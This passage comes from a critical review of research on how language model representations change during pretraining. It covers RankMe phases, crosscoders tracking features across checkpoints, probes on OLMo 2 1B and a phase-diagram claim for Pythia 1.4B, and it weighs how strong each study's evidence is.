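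The pattern holds for different numbers of passages, passage lengths and test texts. It also appears at intermediate layers, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of a global change. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers have similar vectors and tend to change at the same time. The Pythia models of different sizes may also agree simply because they were all trained on the same text in the same order with the same settings. The OLMo 2 results are better evidence that the pattern is general.

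To connect the phases to behaviour, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an "∞-gram" model, which finds the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts from what followed it there. On the trivia questions they used, that stretch was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so agreement mostly shows that Pythia has learned short phrases. Agreement peaked towards the end of the entropy-seeking phase, then levelled off or fell slightly. This is the best independent support for the second boundary, and it fits the order in which Michaelov and colleagues saw n-gram correlations peak.

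Accuracy on the trivia questions rose abruptly at about the same point. Li and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to use longer contexts, but trivia questions are short and mainly test factual recall, so the models may just have learned more facts. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose in both of the later phases. RankMe and SciQ accuracy were negatively correlated across checkpoints of the larger Pythia models (−0.64 to −0.89). Since accuracy improved both while RankMe rose and while it fell, a low RankMe can't be what makes a model accurate.

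### Three stages or one curve with two turns

RankMe changes most slowly at its turning points, so they aren't transitions. Turning points can still be stage boundaries, and Hoogland and colleagues used a peak and a trough this way, but a turning point alone doesn't show that anything abrupt happened.

The simplest curve that falls, rises and falls again is a cubic such as 3x − x³, where x could be the logarithm of the number of tokens on a suitable scale. It turns at x = −1 and x = 1, but one formula describes the whole curve, and nothing else happens at those points. The timing of such turns is also hard to determine. The curve stays below its peak by no more than 5% of its total rise for about an eighth of the length of the rising phase on either side. If that phase covers a 100-fold increase in tokens, an error of 5% of the rise could move the apparent peak by a factor of about 1.8 in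 either direction.

The mechanism that Li and colleagues propose is itself a single smooth process. They studied a toy model in which one matrix turns the input into a few features and a second matrix turns the features into scores for a handful of possible tokens. They trained it by gradient descent on the same loss that language models use. Some tokens were more common than others, and there were fewer features than tokens. Training then went as follows:

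1. The model first separates the common tokens, and the main directions of the two matrices line up.
2. The features spread out as the model becomes more confident about the common tokens, so RankMe rises.
3. The model starts to separate the rare tokens. It has no spare directions for them, so it reuses existing ones, and the strongest direction grows most. RankMe falls.

RankMe rose but never fell again when all tokens were equally common, when there were about as many features as tokens, or when the loss was squared error. Removing any one of the three ingredients therefore prevented compression in this toy model.

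Li and colleagues also prove that each direction's strength grows at a rate proportional to its current strength. If every direction grew by the same percentage, the shares of variance would stay the same, and so would RankMe. For RankMe to fall, the strongest direction must also get a stronger push from the data, as it does in their simulation.

The toy model follows the same equations throughout, but it learns common tokens before rare ones. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens with no clear line between common and rare, so the second and third steps would probably overlap a great deal in a large model.

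RankMe can also fall without any direction shrinking. If 100 directions have a variance of 1 each and one more has a variance of 25, RankMe is 66. If only the largest variance changes, growing to 100, RankMe drops to 20. The directions with the most variance seem to contribute little to some tasks. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten directions from Pythia 1B, its accuracy on SciQ went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, which is about chance. They conclude that researchers should measure the whole spectrum. But RankMe weights each direction by its variance, so growth in a few directions that SciQ doesn't need could produce most of a "compression" phase. Recalculating RankMe without the top ten directions would show how much of the phase comes from them.

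Researchers calculate RankMe separately for each checkpoint, so its turns are not the artefact that random walks produce in principal components. There may be more than two turns. Li and colleagues note that OLMo 2 7B's representations may expand and compress again late in pretraining, in which case the number of phases depends on how long the developers train the model.

### Matching features across checkpoints

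RankMe measures how the vectors spread out but not what they represent. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) examines what they represent using a crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns. Two autoencoders trained on different checkpoints would produce unrelated dictionaries, with no way to match the features in one to those in the other.

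A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for several checkpoints. It combines the vectors that the checkpoints produce for the same token into a single list of feature strengths. It then has to reconstruct each checkpoint's vector from this list, using separate output weights for each checkpoint. A feature therefore responds to the same tokens at every checkpoint, but its output weights can differ. A penalty pushes these weights towards zero for any checkpoint whose vectors can be reconstructed without the feature.

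Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. They then estimated how much each feature contributes to choosing the correct verb form, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is", by approximating the effect of setting it to zero. For some features of Pythia 1B, the total effect divides between three checkpoints like this:

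| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word ending "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The word piece "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models move from features for particular tokens to more general grammatical ones. The first, third and fourth rows fit this description. The second is harder to explain, because its feature almost stops mattering at 4 billion tokens and then matters again.

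The timing comes from an earlier step that tracked accuracy on verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer vectors between checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) at 128 million tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion, with a smaller bend at 1 billion. OLMo 1B changed in staggered steps at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. In BLOOM, accuracy jumped within the first 6 billion tokens and levelled off after 55 billion. The vectors in OLMo and BLOOM kept changing after accuracy levelled off.

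Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints for their crosscoders at these suspected transitions, so the crosscoders aren't independent evidence that the transitions are real. Features would also differ between three checkpoints of a model that changed steadily, especially when the gaps are as large as the 70-fold increase in tokens between the last two columns. A useful control would be a crosscoder trained on three checkpoints from a period without a suspected transition. If just as many features changed over a similar increase in tokens, the suspected transitions wouldn't be special.

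### Representations that form gradually

Some representations form without any visible jump. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed how a transformer learns to represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In trained models, the vectors for numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, so the vectors for 13, 23 and 33 are partly alike. The paper measured the strength of these patterns and how well a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector. Both measures rose smoothly throughout training.

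The model had only about 300 million parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens. Fully trained models of up to 671 billion parameters contain the same kind of structure, but Fu and colleagues did not track how it forms in models above a billion parameters. Both measures summarise a thousand numbers, so they could hide separate jumps in individual ones.

One possible reason for the smooth rise is that the text contains many clues about numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for last digits after normal training. It scored 29 when the team replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from other texts. Cutting the text into windows of 2 tokens gave a score of 41, and windows of 64 gave 72. Since each clue adds something, learning doesn't depend on any single one. The same architecture behaved differently when Fu and colleagues trained it only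 on three-digit addition. With one optimizer, one of two runs showed grokking and the other never generalised.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, provides evidence from a model above a billion parameters. The study covers 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from step 0 to step 36,000 at intervals of about 2.1 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish two kinds of sentence from the model's vectors:

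| How the sentences differ | First step with at least 70% accuracy | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A morally loaded word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 1,000 | 96% |
| A positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 98% |
| Mild words that matter morally only in context | 5,000 | 77% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 6,000 | 77% |

The fixed threshold exaggerates the spread in this apparent sequence of stages. Accuracy of 70% is 43% of the way from chance to the final level in the first row, and 74% of the way in the third. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the order matches how easily a classifier can separate the sentences using only their individual words.

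In a stricter test of moral meaning in context, the probe's accuracy passed 70% earlier, at step 3,000 rather than 5,000. In this test, the probe learns from three types of sentence and has to classify a fourth. Its accuracy was 55% at the start, 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000. The rise was fairly gradual, since training had to increase at least 2.5-fold to take accuracy from 10% to 90% of its total gain.

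Reblitz-Richardson describes the first two probes as rising from chance to their final level within a single 1,000-step interval. But the probe for morally loaded words had reached only 76% at step 1,000, about halfway from chance to its final level, so its rise also continued past its first checkpoint.

Once a probe's accuracy levels off, it can't show whether the representation is still changing. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the vectors and measured how much was needed to push accuracy below 60%. For morally loaded words, this noise level fell from about 18 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy without noise stayed near 95%. This suggests that the representation kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off.

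Most of that change disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson controlled for vector size. The same amount of noise does more damage to small vectors than to large ones, and the typical size of a vector varies between layers and during training. When each layer's vectors were rescaled to the same typical size at every checkpoint, the noise level rose only from 13.8 to 15.0 over the same period. In OLMo 3 7B, the level rose from 2.9 to 6.2 during pretraining, but this result comes from only five checkpoints, without rescaling. The noise test therefore gives little evidence of stages or of gradual change after step 4,000.

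### A phase diagram for Pythia 1.4B

In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that training takes Pythia 1.4B through a phase transition. They studied how vectors change from layer to layer by calculating two numbers at every layer for each of 96 long documents. The document dimension is the effective number of directions in which a document's token vectors vary. The document's distinguishability is how far its average vector lies from the average of the other documents, relative to the variation within the document.

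These two numbers place the document at a point on a diagram, and the points from successive layers form a path. In eight finished models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the paths all settled in the same small region, which Song and colleagues call the working phase. They also built 156 networks with random weights in the layers. Only 8 of these ended mostly in that region, and the others drifted away from it.

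In Pythia 1.4B, almost none of the points from the deeper layers were in the working phase at step 256, but by step 512 the vast majority were. Song and colleagues also estimated how strongly a path's movement at one layer continues at the next. This quantity, which they call inertia, dropped to nearly zero in the same interval.

There was clearly a large change, but calling it a phase transition is speculative. Pythia has no checkpoint between these two steps, so it is unknown how quickly the change happened. The share of points in a region also depends on the threshold chosen for the region's edge. Inertia is better evidence because it doesn't depend on such a threshold, and it changed far more in this interval than between later checkpoints. However, the rate at which neighbouring paths converge turned positive without a jump.

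The deeper layers' points were also in the working phase at step 0, before any training. Song and colleagues explain that the untrained network's path is only passing through that phase. This is plausible because its inertia was still high, but it means that a point's position on the diagram doesn't determine its phase. In physics, a phase transition gets sharper as the system gets larger. This result comes from one run of one model, and showing the same sharpening would require following several model sizes with closely spaced checkpoints.

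The document dimension fell sharply, recovered and fell again late in training, much like RankMe. This modestly supports Li and colleagues' pattern because it comes from variation within documents rather than between passages, although the models were again from the Pythia family.

### Whether the boundaries coincide

The table puts these results next to earlier ones for the same or closely related models. It gives the interval where a change happened between two checkpoints.

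| Model | Change | Billions of tokens | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | Paths through the layers enter the working phase | 0.54–1.07 | Song and colleagues |
| Pythia 1B | Verb agreement and middle-layer vectors change | 0.13–4 | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Pythia 1B | Three induction heads | 1.1–6.3 | Xu |
| Pythia, 1B to 12B | RankMe stops falling | Around 3 | Li and colleagues |
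| Pythia 1B | Half of the heads are attention sinks | 80–300 | Xu |
| OLMo 1B | Verb agreement and middle-layer vectors change | Around 2, 4 and 33 | Bayazit and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B | Three induction heads | 10–23 | Xu |
| OLMo 1B | Half of the heads are attention sinks | 117–264 | Xu |
| OLMo 2 1B | Probe for morally loaded words reaches 70% | 0–2.1 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| OLMo 2 1B | Probe for grammar reaches 70% | 10.5–12.6 | Reblitz-Richardson |

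(The figure of 3 billion for RankMe assumes that it turns when the learning-rate warmup ends. Xu and Bayazit and colleagues may have used different releases of OLMo 1B.)

In Pythia, several changes happen within the first few billion tokens and could share a boundary. Induction heads probably start to form at about 0.8 billion tokens, during the interval when the paths enter the working phase. But these intervals are too wide to show that the changes coincide. The verb agreement interval covers 43% of the range from 0.1 to 300 billion tokens on a log scale, so an unrelated change would fall inside it almost half the time.

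The OLMo models give less reason to expect a shared boundary. OLMo 1B improved at verb agreement at 2 and 4 billion tokens, before it had three induction heads, and most of its attention sinks formed much later. In OLMo 2 1B, the probes for morally loaded words and grammar reach the threshold at least 8 billion tokens apart, although the choice of threshold accounts for some of that gap.

The second turn in RankMe isn't in the table because it has no published token count. Researchers could date it in OLMo 2 1B and compare its timing with changes in verb agreement, the probes and the attention heads at the same checkpoints. The 37 early checkpoints are close enough together to distinguish a change at 4 billion tokens from one at 12 billion, and none of these measurements requires retraining the language model. Studying changes in the first 2 billion tokens would still require new checkpoints.
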